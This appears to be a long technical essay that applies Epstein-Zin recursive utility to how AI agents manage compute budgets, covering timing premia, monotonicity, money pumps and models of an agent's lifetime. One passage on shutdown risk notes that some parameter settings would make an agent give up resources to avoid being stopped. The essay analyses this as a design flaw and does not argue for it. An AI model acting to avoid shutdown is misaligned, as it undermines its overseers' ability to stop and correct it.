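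In this model, monthly consumption growth has a fixed average, a passing shock with standard deviation σ, and a small component that fades slowly. A fraction a of that component carries over each month, and its own shocks have standard deviation φσ. When ψ is 1 and σ is constant, the premium is

1 − exp(−½(γ−1) × β²σ²/(1−β²) × K), with K = 1 + φ²β²/(1−aβ)².

K measures the effect of persistence. With the model's figures (β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, φ = 0.044 and a = 0.979), K is about 4.7 and the premium is 27% for γ = 10. Without the slow component, K would be 1 and the premium about 7%.

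The rest of the formula reflects the same order of steps as in the three-date example. If the agent learns of a shock t months away only when it happens, γ applies to the full shock, and discounting then multiplies the risk penalty by β^t. If the agent learns everything next month, discounting shrinks the shock before γ applies. The penalty depends on the square of the shock, so discounting multiplies it by roughly β^(2t). Over all future months, learning early removes almost half of the total penalty when β is close to 1.

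Epstein and colleagues also computed premia for other values of ψ and other models of consumption.

| Consumption risk | γ | ψ | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Independent growth each month | 2 | 0.1 | −1.1% |
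| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

In the case with the 31% premium, the same person would give up 57% of consumption to remove the risk entirely. Epstein and colleagues find premiums this large implausible, though they concede that their judgment rests on introspection. They also argue that anxiety about the future can't justify them. Anxiety grows with the length of the wait, so an anxious person would change their mind about a gamble as its date approached, which recursive utility rules out. Kreps and Porteus had suggested that early news might help with planning that the model leaves out, but nobody has shown that this could produce a premium of 30%.

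If the model leaves out planning that an AI agent would do, it is better to add that planning to the model, so that the designer can see how much the agent should pay for a forecast and why. The figures also suggest that an agent will overpay most for news about changes with lasting effects, such as a permanent change in the price of compute.

### Whether people have such a preference

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, tested 61 people in Berlin for such a preference. Subjects attended two 90-minute sessions, four weeks apart, each divided between watching YouTube and a dull task of moving sliders on a screen. The experiment used these activities instead of money because people can use early news about income to plan their spending. A coin toss decided whether subjects would spend almost all of the second session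 working or almost all of it watching videos. They could choose to have the toss five weeks before that session or at its start, and the researchers varied how much work subjects had to do in the first session if they chose the late toss.

On average, subjects would give up 4.5% of their expected viewing time to learn early. The median was zero, 59% would give up less than 2%, and about 15% would give up more than 10%. In the version published in 2022 under the same title, the average is around 5%. Kubler and colleagues, citing that version, report that roughly 40% of subjects were indifferent to timing.

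The researchers also measured each person's attitudes to risk and time with separate choices and used the Epstein-Zin formula to predict that person's premium. The predictions had no significant relation to the premia people revealed in the working paper, and the correlation was negative in the published version. This is stronger evidence against the formula than the small average premium, because choices about five weeks of video time can't show how much people would give up to settle the risks of a lifetime early.

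By contrast, *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* finds support for a preference for early news in US share options before central bank meetings, using a test it derives from asset returns around major economic announcements. But even if investors have this preference, a principal who is indifferent to timing has no reason to want an agent that spends the budget on getting news early.

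### Why no standard objective has everything

A designer might want to keep separate parameters but drop the premium. Kubler and colleagues identify three desirable properties: the agent carries out its plans, risk is fully separated from time, and the agent can be indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. Standard models cannot combine all three when the agent may face any kind of plan. Kreps and Porteus had already proved a central part of this result, that if an agent with their kind of recursive objective doesn't care when it gets news, the objective must reduce to expected utility, which ties γ to ψ.

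Time-additive utility gives up separation, and Epstein-Zin preferences give up indifference to timing. The date-by-date rule of Selden and Stux gives up consistency, as in the earlier example of the agent that abandoned its schedule when a job turned out to be hard. The rule's full name is dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent (DOCE) utility. It values a plan today at

u(c₀) + βu(ĉ₁) + β²u(ĉ₂) + …,

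where ĉ_t is the certainty equivalent of use at date t, calculated with γ from today's odds. The function u is the power function with 1/ψ in place of γ. Because each ĉ_t depends only on today's odds for that date, it makes no difference when the agent will get the news. In the three-date example, ĉ₂ is 1.6. With the same weights on the dates as before, the plan is worth 1.125 whether the toss happens at the middle date or the last.

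An investor's DOCE plans are still consistent under the earlier condition that past events do not affect M, the certainty-equivalent return on the best available holding. The share of the budget that the agent wants to spend depends on M and ψ, so the agent has no reason to revise that share when only the size of the reserve changes.

Kubler and colleagues prove that, under this condition, DOCE and Epstein-Zin agents with the same parameters make identical choices. So if the price of compute changes independently each period, both agents keep the same reserve. They differ only when they can choose the timing of news, which an ordinary budget problem does not include. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) notes that most economic applications of Epstein-Zin preferences never involve such a choice. It derives a similar separation, with no timing premium, from narrow bracketing,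 which means judging risks one at a time instead of together. The premium is thus mainly a problem for agents that can buy forecasts or choose when to run tests.

The condition fails if, for example, a price rise today makes another one likely tomorrow. A DOCE agent that foresees its own changes of mind then does worse, by its original standard, than one bound to its first plan. This is the loss of about 1% to 4% mentioned earlier, though Kubler and colleagues report about 7% for ψ = 1.5 in their detailed results. The loss grew with the length of the plan but had nearly levelled off by 60 periods. They warn against comparing these losses directly with timing premia, which come from different models of risk.

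A principal could avoid the loss by binding the agent to its original plan, including what it should do after each possible event. But the agent would then sometimes carry out instructions that its objective now ranks lower, such as the uneven schedule for the hard job.

DOCE is also indifferent to whether bad periods come together, a weakness that matters more for a safety margin. Suppose the earlier gamble between 120 and 90 units applies to every period, with γ at 10 and ψ at 2. Under DOCE, this is worth 96.4 units a period whether one toss settles every period or each period has its own toss. Under Epstein-Zin, the single toss is also worth 96.4, but separate tosses are worth 103.9 because good and bad periods can offset one another. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies this aversion to persistent risks, which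 give an agent more information about its future but less chance to hedge.

An agent that treats a lasting loss the same as a run of unrelated small ones seems poorly suited to protecting a reserve. If a designer has to accept either that defect or the timing premium, the timing premium may be easier to manage, since a limit on forecasting can contain it.

### Other ways to reduce the premium

One alternative is to replace the certainty equivalent with a percentile of the plan's future value. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) describes preferences of this kind, in which the choice of percentile sets the attitude to risk and a separate parameter sets ψ. In the three-date example, an agent that plans on the 30th percentile values the plan at 1 regardless of when the toss happens. Combining the outcomes with certain use doesn't change their ranking, so the order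 of the two steps no longer matters. This indifference to timing can fail when early news settles several uncertain amounts at once. A percentile also ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. An agent that plans on the 5th percentile would give no weight to a 1% chance of losing a database.

In *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty*, Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz (2014) keep the power formula but apply risk aversion γ to uncertainty that is resolved next period and a lower value, γ̃, to later uncertainty. They cite three experiments in which between 40% and 60% of subjects were less risk-averse about more distant gambles. They also wanted to keep the long-run-risk model while avoiding the 85% timing premium that a later calibration of it implies under ordinary Epstein-Zin preferences.

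Early news now has a cost, because it turns distant risks into immediate ones, which the agent dislikes more. In the three-date example with γ at 2, lowering γ̃ to 1.5 makes the premium exactly zero. In a version of the long-run-risk model with ψ = 1, Andries and colleagues show that the agent prefers early news only if

γ > 1 + (1+β)(γ−γ̃).

With γ at 10 and β close to 1, the agent prefers to learn early only if γ̃ is above 5.5. Below that, it prefers to learn late, even though both of its risk-aversion parameters may be well above 1/ψ.

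This agent is consistent about riskless plans but not about risky ones. Suppose γ is 10 and γ̃ is 2, and a gamble two periods from now could fix the agent's use at 25 or 50 units a period from then on. The agent can take a certain 30 units instead, and it decides next period. Today it values the gamble at 33.3 and plans to accept it. Next period, when the gamble is only one period away, the agent values it at 27.0 and takes the 30. A principal who had approved the plan would have to allow for the agent being more cautious than the plan implied.

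## Are the resulting choices rational?

Setting γ and ψ separately can do more than make an agent willing to pay for early news. An Epstein-Zin agent may also prefer to combine a larger gain with a longer wait, or choose a plan that turns out worse than another available plan whatever happens. An outsider who controls when the agent gets news can sometimes make it pay twice to end up where it started. Some of these choices reflect a preference that a principal could share, and others are mistakes.

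### Pairing the larger gain with the earlier date

Suppose an agent uses 100 units of compute in every period, and its principal is about to raise that amount permanently. A coin toss just before the first period determines how large the increase is and when it starts. Under option A, the agent gets either 20% more from the first period on or 10% more from the second. Under option B, it gets either 10% more from the first period on or 20% more from the second.

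Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, call an agent stochastically impatient if it always prefers to pair the larger amount with the earlier date, as option A does. Their definition also covers temporary changes and cuts, and with cuts the agent prefers to pair the larger cut with the later date. A time-additive agent that discounts the future is always stochastically impatient.

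The table gives the value of each option when ψ is 2 and β is 0.9. The row with γ = 0.5 is the time-additive case.

| γ | Value of option A | Value of option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 114.4 | 113.9 |
| 2 | 114.2 | 113.8 |
| 10 | 113.2 | 113.3 |

Option A contains the best outcome, 20% from the start, and the worst, 10% after a delay. Option B contains the two in between. A has the higher average discounted utility because it delays the smaller gain, but it also has the wider spread. An agent with a high enough γ cares mostly about the worst outcome, so it picks B.

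Dillenberger and colleagues prove that, for γ and ψ other than 1, an Epstein-Zin agent is stochastically impatient if and only if

1 > γ ≥ 1/ψ or 1 < γ ≤ 1/ψ.

The upper limits on γ come from gains. A rise in utility of g per period adds an amount proportional to w × g to the plan's discounted utility, where w is 1 if the rise starts immediately and β if it starts a period later. Suppose the agent starts with almost no utility, so this gain is nearly all it has. If it valued outcomes by their logarithm, the pairing would make no difference, because log(w × g) = log w + log g. An agent that dislikes spread more than the logarithm implies will pick B.

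When ψ is above 1, an Epstein-Zin agent in effect raises discounted utility to the power θ, where θ = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ) as before. A power function is more curved than the logarithm when its exponent is negative, which here means γ is above 1. A similar calculation gives the limit of 1/ψ when ψ is below 1.

The lower limits on γ come from considering cuts as well as gains. If γ is too low, the agent prefers more spread in discounted utility and sometimes prefers the larger cut to come first. A 2020 version of the paper considered only gains and had no lower limit.

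Both cases of the condition amount to 0 < θ ≤ 1, the same range in which Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome showed that every plan has exactly one value in continuous time. A network monitor with γ = 2 and ψ = 0.1 falls inside this range, but the archive-searching program, with γ = 10 and ψ = 2, falls outside it, as does any agent whose γ is above both 1 and 1/ψ.

Dillenberger and colleagues know of no applied work with Epstein-Zin preferences that stays within the limits. With γ at 10 and β at 0.998, as in Bansal and Yaron's long-run-risk model, an agent picks B for increases of 10% and 20% whenever ψ is above about 0.26, and Bansal and Yaron set ψ at 1.5. Less risk-averse agents need larger increases before they pick B. In two other published calibrations, both with ψ at 2, an agent with γ at 6.4 picks B for increases of 20% and 30%, and an agent with γ at 4 picks it for 35% and 40%. An agent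 with γ and ψ both at 2 picks B only if the larger increase exceeds 125%.

The same conflict arises in other theories of risk. In continuous time, Dillenberger and colleagues find violations in models that distort probabilities or give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, at least in the forms economists usually use.

Choosing B is not obviously a mistake. In the first period, A gives 120 units or 100, while B gives 110 or 100. In every later period, both options give 120 or 110 with equal chances. A is therefore never worse in any single period, and the date-by-date rule of Selden and Stux selects it. The case for B depends on how outcomes combine across periods. Under B, an agent that gets 100 in the first period gets 120 in every later period, so it never receives the lower amount both at first and afterwards.

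An agent that protects a reserve has good reason to avoid bad luck that lasts through a whole plan, and a principal could share this attitude after seeing both options. Preferring B is therefore permissible, although it may surprise a principal who thinks of the agent as simply impatient.

Evidence on whether people show stochastic impatience is mixed. Dillenberger and colleagues cite one experiment that supports it, using assets that pay in different periods and states, and another in which most people disliked gambling on when a prize would arrive. In a broad class of models, that dislike is incompatible with stochastic impatience.

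The choice between A and B is also a simple test for a trained agent. If the agent discounts the future and chooses B, its γ differs from 1/ψ. Choosing A proves little, since the amounts may be too small to make the agent switch to B.

### Plans that turn out worse whatever happens

A monotone agent never takes an action when another would be better in every state of the world. Bommier and colleagues compare this to ruling out dominated strategies in game theory. Epstein-Zin preferences are not monotone, as in the earlier database check example, unless ψ = 1 or γ = 1/ψ.

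The same problem can affect an ordinary reserve. In the earlier example, an agent had 100 units for two periods and an even chance of a top-up of 40. With γ at 10 and ψ at 2, it kept 51.8 units. Had it known whether the top-up was coming, it would have kept 30 units if it was and 50 if it wasn't. Keeping 50 would therefore have been better than keeping 51.8 in both cases.

*A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave* (Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand, 2016) gives a starker example, with ψ = 2, γ = 1.5 and no discounting. The table multiplies their amounts by ten and gives each value as the equivalent constant use per period.

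| Plan | Use now | Use next period | Value if the low amount comes | Value if the high amount comes | Value before the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 or 70 | 22.5 | 54.0 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 or 90 | 22.4 | 48.7 | 30.4 |

Plan 1 is better in both cases, but the agent chooses plan 2 because it applies γ to next period's use before taking present use into account. Taken alone, the gamble between 10 and 70 units has a certainty equivalent of only 21, compared with 43 for the gamble between 25 and 90. But the 10 units would follow a period with 40, so plan 1's bad outcome is no worse overall than plan 2's. The same order of steps produces the timing premium.

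Epstein-Zin agents prefer a plan that gives more in every period on every branch. *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment* (2019) calls them monotone in this weaker sense. The stricter form of monotonicity fails only when one plan gives more at some dates and less at others, so that which plan is better depends on the agent's own ranking of riskless plans.

A person might defend plan 2 because it makes the wait less frightening. That defence does not apply to a program whose principal cares only about the work it does. Whichever amount came, plan 2 led to a worse outcome by the agent's own ranking, so choosing it is a defect.

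The lack of monotonicity may matter little in practice. Keeping 51.8 units instead of 50 lowers the plan's value by less than 0.5% in either case. Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand also report that Epstein-Zin agents behaved much like agents with a monotone objective in their model of saving over a lifetime.

### The risk-sensitive alternative

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, worked out which recursive objectives are monotone. *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014) had already given a similar answer for stationary Kreps-Porteus preferences. One family, Uzawa preferences, lets the discount factor vary with present use but keeps to expected utility. The other, which does separate the two attitudes, consists of the risk-sensitive preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent:

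V_t = u(c_t) − (β/k) log E_t[exp(−kV_{t+1})].

This is the earlier formula for valuing permanent failure, without the factor 1−β on present utility. As before, k sets risk aversion and u sets ψ. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes time-additive utility. *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences* (2015) describes the formula as a bridge between recursive utility and risk-sensitive control, a branch of engineering. Economists also interpret k as a measure of how much an agent distrusts its own model.

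The agent already knows c_t, so its utility can move inside the average:

V_t = −(β/k) log E_t[exp(−(k/β)(u(c_t) + βV_{t+1}))].

The expression u(c_t) + βV_{t+1} is the value of the whole plan once the agent has learned next period's news. If this value is higher under one plan than under another for every possible piece of news, that plan also has a higher V_t. A risk-sensitive agent with ψ = 2 and no discounting would therefore choose plan 1 in the table, whatever its k.

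The proof in the *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* (2017) shows why so few formulas are monotone. On a suitable scale, a monotone agent's certainty equivalent must rise by exactly x when every outcome rises by x. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the agent added present utility before or after it adjusted for risk. The exponential formula meets this requirement. With the power formula in Epstein-Zin preferences, doubling every outcome instead doubles the certainty equivalent.

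An Epstein-Zin agent with ψ = 1 is a risk-sensitive agent with u = log c and k = (1−β)(γ−1), because its aggregator multiplies present use and future value, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Risk-sensitive preferences have their own drawbacks. They still make an agent prefer early news when k is positive. Their attitude to risk also depends on the size of the budget, unless ψ is 1. For a gamble that fixes use at the same amount in every future period, effective relative risk aversion is

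1/ψ + (k/(1−β)) × c^(1−1/ψ).

Suppose ψ is 2 and k is chosen so that this figure is 10 for an agent that uses 100 units per period. If the agent uses 10,000 units instead, the figure rises to about 95. With ψ at 0.5, it would fall from 10 to about 2. A designer would have to reset k whenever the scale of the work changed, but could leave γ unchanged.

Nor does monotonicity guarantee stochastic impatience. Dillenberger and colleagues show that a risk-sensitive agent has that property if and only if the gap between the highest and lowest possible u is at most

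−log(β)/(kβ).

If resource use can take any positive value, logarithmic and power utility have no such maximum gap, so the property fails for every positive k. One well-known model of asset prices uses logarithmic utility and a risk aversion of at least 46. An agent with those settings picks option B.

An agent whose resource use stays within fixed limits can satisfy stochastic impatience, but only if it is not very risk-averse. In the earlier example of permanent failure, success was worth 1, failure was worth 0 and k was 5. With β at 0.95, that corresponds to a k of 0.25 in the formula here, and the largest permitted gap is about 0.22, well below the example's gap of 1. An agent cautious enough to take a small risk of failure seriously will usually violate the condition.

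Among Epstein-Zin agents whose resource use can take any positive value, only time-additive ones are both monotone and stochastically impatient. If a designer has to give up one property to separate risk aversion from preferences about timing, stochastic impatience is the easier one to lose, because an agent that violates it dislikes a particular combination of risks, whereas one that violates monotonicity can choose a plan that turns out worse however the uncertainty resolves.

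### Which axioms the agent keeps

Philosophers often defend expected utility with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent with less than it started with. In a simple example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A, so it ends up with A again but less money.

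Gustafsson examines four axioms that together imply expected utility. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third does not change their order. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs the other outcomes. Gustafsson considers the money-pump arguments for the first three compelling.

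Kreps-Porteus agents, which include Epstein-Zin agents, have a complete and transitive ranking of temporal lotteries, so a simple cycle of trades cannot exploit them. They also satisfy continuity, unless the designer gives failure a value of zero and sets risk aversion γ to 1 or more. Independence holds when the agent compares lotteries that are settled at the same date, but it can fail when the agent compares whole plans whose uncertainty is resolved over several dates.

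Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, traces this failure to its source. Three principles about decisions over time together imply independence:

- Under dynamic consistency, the agent carries out the plan it chose.
- Under separability, it ignores what might have happened on branches that are now closed.
- Under plan reduction, it treats two plans as equal if they lead to the same results with the same odds.

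Kreps-Porteus agents satisfy dynamic consistency and separability but violate plan reduction. They treat two coin tosses on the same day as one lottery, but not two tosses a month apart.

The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1980s that violating independence is a mistake. If only consequences matter, an agent should not care how a decision tree is arranged. If it also chooses at each point as it would if the tree began there, its choices must satisfy independence. An Epstein-Zin agent does care how the tree is arranged, because the date of a coin toss matters to it even when the results are the same. Faria defends such agents by arguing that a person may reasonably value hope, and so want to leave a question open for longer.

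Mark Machina replied to Hammond in 1989 by giving up separability. An agent that violates independence can still stick to its plan if it continues to count risks that it ran but that did not materialise. An Epstein-Zin agent is consistent while looking only forward, but an agent with the date-by-date rule has to count those past risks to stick to its plan. Machina's argument would justify binding the date-by-date agent to its uneven schedule for the hard job because the job might have been easy.

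Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, consider agents that rank riskless plans by discounted utility and whose choices don't depend on the scale of the budget. They show that unless such an agent maximises ordinary expected utility, it cannot have both consistency over time and a ranking of risky plans that depends only on the odds of each level of lifetime utility. Epstein and Zin kept consistency, while Chew and Epstein explored keeping the second property instead and had to model a single consumer as a game between its present and future selves.

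Dropping plan reduction seems permissible for a person, because people experience the wait to learn an outcome. An AI agent's principal may not care when the agent learns something. If so, Hammond's premise is correct for that principal, and the agent's departure from it is a disadvantage.

### Whether a trader can exploit the agent

The usual way to exploit an agent that violates independence relies on the agent changing its mind. As Faria explains, the agent pays a fee to swap plan X for plan Y because it prefers Y at the start. When it is time to act, it prefers X and pays a second fee to switch back. An Epstein-Zin agent that knows which choices and news lie ahead does not change its mind in this way, so it will not pay the second fee.

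A trader can still get the agent to give up resources for useless news. In the three-date example with γ = 2 and ψ = 1, the agent would give up about 5% of today's use to have a coin tossed earlier. It then has less compute than if it had refused, whichever way the coin lands, but by its own ranking it is no worse off because it values early news. The trader cannot repeat the sale on the same toss. Once the coin has landed, there is nothing left to reveal, and before then the agent would require compensation to move the toss back to its later date. The agent can therefore lose at most its timing premium on a given uncertainty, though the trader can make another sale whenever a new uncertainty arises.

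News that arrives unexpectedly is more dangerous. Suppose an agent holds plan 1 from the table above and believes it will learn next period's amount only after it has used its present units. A trader offers plan 2 in exchange for 0.5 units of present use, and the agent accepts. The trader then has the amount announced immediately. Whatever the amount is, the agent now prefers plan 1 and will give up another 0.3 units to return to it. The agent ends up with its original plan and 0.8 fewer units.

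The trader didn't need to know the amount in advance. A time-additive agent, a risk-sensitive agent or an Epstein-Zin agent with ψ = 1 could also regret a trade after a surprise announcement, but only for some announcements. If plan 1 were better under every possible announcement, these agents would never have preferred plan 2. An Epstein-Zin agent with other settings would have refused the first trade if it had known the announcement would come early.

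AI agents often get unexpected news, such as a price list that appears early or a test that finishes ahead of schedule. A designer who keeps the Epstein-Zin formula could guard against this loss by making the agent compare two plans under each possible result before paying to switch, and refuse any switch that loses under every result. Like the limit on forecasting, this safeguard would override the objective.

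## What stands in for an investor's consumption, wealth and lifetime?

The Epstein-Zin formula describes someone who consumes goods in every period, owns wealth that carries over and lives until an uncertain date. The examples so far have used compute for both consumption and wealth. This works for some agents, but for others it changes what γ and ψ mean or invalidates the rules derived from them.

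### Consumption

Compute is a means to finishing a task, and developers usually treat it that way in training. For example, the agent in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gets its only reward when the interaction ends. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that a single final reward is common when developers train language models by rewarding good results, and that the discount factor is usually 1.

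An agent trained like this has no flow of anything to value. Suppose a designer applies the formula anyway, with ψ above 1 and use set to zero until the last period. Each earlier step then reduces to

V_t = β^(ψ/(ψ−1)) × CE_t,

so ψ only changes how heavily the agent discounts. If the task has a fixed length, the agent ranks plans by the certainty equivalent of the final reward, which is ordinary expected utility. If the reward is simply pass or fail, γ drops out too, because the plan with the best chance of passing is best at any γ for which the formula can rank the plans. Separate parameters are useful only if something of value arrives in more than one period.

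The simplest stand-in for consumption is spending, as in the earlier examples. A trading agent can treat consumption as an accounting entry, but an agent that spends compute uses it up. If an agent values spending and its task needs only 60 of its 100 units of compute, it has a reason to use the other 40 anyway.

Valuing progress on the task avoids this. Suppose progress in each period is c^a with a = 0.5, so that four times the compute brings twice the progress. An agent with constant γ and ψ over progress then acts exactly like an agent with different constants over compute:

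1 − 1/ψ(compute) = a × (1 − 1/ψ(progress))

1 − γ(compute) = a × (1 − γ(progress)).

If γ is 10 and ψ is 2 over progress, they are 5.5 and 1.33 over compute. Both move toward 1 without crossing it, so higher risk aversion still changes the reserve in the same direction. If the principal cares only about total progress and not about when it happens, ψ is infinite over progress but only 2 over compute. The agent spreads its compute across periods because returns diminish within each one, so its spending pattern reflects the task as much as its preferences.

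The principal's benefit is even closer to what matters, and it can come at a different time from the work. If the principal reads all the documents at the end of the month, one that the archive-searching program finds on the first night is worth as much as one it finds on the last. That calls for a very high ψ over documents found. The network monitor still needs a low ψ, because its principal benefits hour by hour. But the agent has to estimate the benefit, whereas it can count the compute it uses.

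### Wealth

The budget equation assumes that unspent compute stays available, but some quotas limit the rate of use. Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput* gives an example in which a customer buys 3,360 tokens per second on a Gemini model. Google enforces the limit over periods of up to 30 seconds, which allows 100,800 tokens in each full period. If unused allowance lapses, R is zero from one period to the next, so the agent can't build a reserve and its safety margin has to come from capacity it leaves free within each period. With a monthly quota, R is about 1 until the month ends and then drops to zero, so the rule for a task with a known last period applies.

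The spending rule also assumes that doubling the budget doubles what the best plan can deliver. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages, and limited each tool to 10, 30 or 100 uses. On a set of hard browsing questions, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3% right with a limit of 10, 10.5% with 30 and 12.6% with 100. At the limit of 100, it made about 14 searches and opened 1.4 pages per question, leaving most of its allowance unused.

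The problem was partly that the agent did not track its budget. When Liu and colleagues gave it a running count of its remaining calls, it got 12.8% right with a limit of only 10 calls. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) similarly found that a low-budget agent that allocated its calls well beat high-budget agents that did not. The return on an agent's reserve depends partly on how well the agent will use it, unlike the return on a bond, which an investor can look up.

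The spending rule still holds under diminishing returns if progress is always the same power of compute, because the two equations above restore the proportions. It fails when there is a threshold. Suppose an agent needs 20 units for a repair. Losing half of a 1,000-unit budget leaves plenty for the repair, but losing half of a 30-unit budget leaves too little. A constant γ counts these losses as equally serious.

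One correction is to apply the power function only to the units above 20. Effective relative risk aversion is then γW/(W − 20), which for γ = 2 is 2.04 at 1,000 units and 6 at 30 units. But the corrected function is undefined below 20 units, where the best policy may be to take risks. If the repair is all that matters, an agent with 15 units should prefer an even chance of 30 or nothing, since 15 units are not enough for the repair. An agent with any positive γ would refuse that gamble. Constant γ fits better when a large budget covers many similar small jobs, so that losing 10% of it means doing about 10% fewer jobs.

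Scale invariance also limits how the designer can value failure. *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment* points out that if preferences must be unaffected by scale and by anything that happens after death, the formula determines the value of being dead, and calls this a limitation. An agent with γ above 1 needs a fixed positive value for failure, which breaks the invariance. In the earlier example with γ at 2 and a 1% chance of a failure worth 10 units, the certainty equivalent was 91.7% of the value of success. If success is worth 1,000 units instead of 100 and failure is still worth 10, the certainty equivalent falls to 50.3% of the value of success.

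The invariance still holds if the value of failure grows with the budget, as in an extension by Flynn and colleagues in which people leave their wealth to heirs. This assumption could suit an agent that returns unused compute to its principal when it stops, but not one whose failure means losing a database, because that loss is equally bad whatever the agent's budget.

### Lifetime

An agent's run can end because a session reaches its limit, a machine crashes or the principal shuts the agent down. Under time-additive utility, if the run continues with probability π and utility after a stop is zero, the weight on the next period is βπ instead of β, so the risk of a stop acts as extra discounting.

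The same is not generally true of Epstein-Zin preferences. In the version that Bommier and colleagues criticise, which leaves the ending out of the average, the weight becomes βπ^(1/θ), where θ = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ). *Optimal mutual insurance against systematic longevity risk* (Armstrong and Dalby, 2024) applies the continuous-time version to pension funds, and there a death rate of λ likewise raises the discount rate by λ/θ. The table gives the weight when β is 0.95 and the run has a 10% chance of ending each period.

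| γ | ψ | θ | Weight on next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 2 | −18 | 0.956 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.173 |

Only the time-additive agent in the first row discounts by the full 10%. The archive-searching program in the third row becomes slightly more patient when it might be shut down. The weight in the last row exceeds 1, which explains the excess saving when γ and ψ are both below 1.

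As with other failures left out of the average, an agent would give up resources to be stopped if γ is above 1, and to avoid being stopped if γ is below 1. A principal probably wants neither. The designer could make the agent indifferent by valuing a stop the same as continuing, but the agent would then ignore the risk of a stop when planning its resource use.

Several copies of an agent may run at once, so the work can continue after one run ends. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study a similar question about people, using time-additive utility. They separate the chance m that one person dies in a period from the chance M that everyone does. A selfish person discounts by (1−M)(1−m). A family line of constant size that values every generation equally discounts only by 1−M, because births replace the dead.

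Suppose that in every hour each copy has a 5% chance of crashing, and a fault in their shared weights or account has a 0.1% chance of stopping all of them. A copy that counts only its own work gives the hundredth hour from now a weight of about 0.005. If another copy can always take over without losing anything, the weight is about 0.90. A designer who used the crash rate as a discount rate would make the copies neglect work that their successors could finish.

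Growiec and Prettner also find that greater extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in prevention. Similarly, an agent that expects a common failure soon has less reason to spend resources on a safety margin that helps only much later. Measures that reduce the common risk itself are an exception, because they also make the future more worth protecting.

When copies share a budget, the designer must decide whether γ applies to each copy's losses or to their combined losses. Suppose 100 copies each face the earlier gamble between 120 and 90 units. With γ at 10, a single copy values it at 96.4 units, as before. If the outcomes are independent and the copies pool their budgets, good and bad results largely cancel out, and the pool is worth about 104.9 units per copy. If all the copies depend on the same price of compute, pooling does not help, and the value stays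 at 96.4. The designer should therefore apply γ to the shared total, and the copies need to know which risks they share.

### The time unit

A discount factor β is meaningful only if the designer specifies the length of a step. If β is 0.99 per step, the weight on a period 1,000 steps away is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If a developer divides the same work into ten long steps with the same β, the weight at the end is about 0.90. Choosing an hourly discount rate and converting it to a per-step β is safer. At 1% an hour, an agent that takes 1,000 steps an hour needs a β of about 0.99999.

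For language models, a step can be a token, a whole response or an entire interaction. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) note in *GEM* that treating the whole interaction as one step effectively fixes the discount factor at 1, which removes the incentive to finish quickly. They treated each response as a step and trained a small model to guess a number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors reduced the number of guesses toward the about 5.6 needed when repeatedly halving the range. *VETTA* (2026) uses one discount factor for turns and another for tokens within the same interaction.

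Saving steps is useful in a guessing game but can reduce a safety margin. If β is 0.99 per step and the only reward comes at the end, a check that takes 50 extra steps cuts the discounted reward by 39%. The check would have to raise the chance of success by about two-thirds to be worth running, even if all 50 steps took only a second.

The length of a period also affects the meaning of ψ, because ψ governs substitution between periods and the formula counts only total use within each one. A network monitor with a low ψ and one-hour periods spreads its work across the day. With one-day periods, its objective allows it to do all the day's work early in the morning. The period should be no longer than the longest gap in monitoring the principal could accept.

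### When an empty budget ends the run

An investor who runs out of money normally still has to live with the debts. An agent may simply stop. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that this difference alone can make an agent take risks that its principal would reject. They use a survival bandit, a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with random payoffs and must stop when its budget reaches zero. Each payoff R changes the budget b to

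b + max(−b, R).

The agent can therefore lose no more than it has. It maximises the expected sum of these limited payoffs over a fixed number of rounds, and its objective includes no risk aversion. The limit on losses makes gambles more attractive, but the prospect of losing all future payoffs after a stop makes them less attractive.

One of their examples is an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction.

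| Action | Payoff | True average | Average the agent counts with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10, or −20 with a 10% chance | 7 | 8 |
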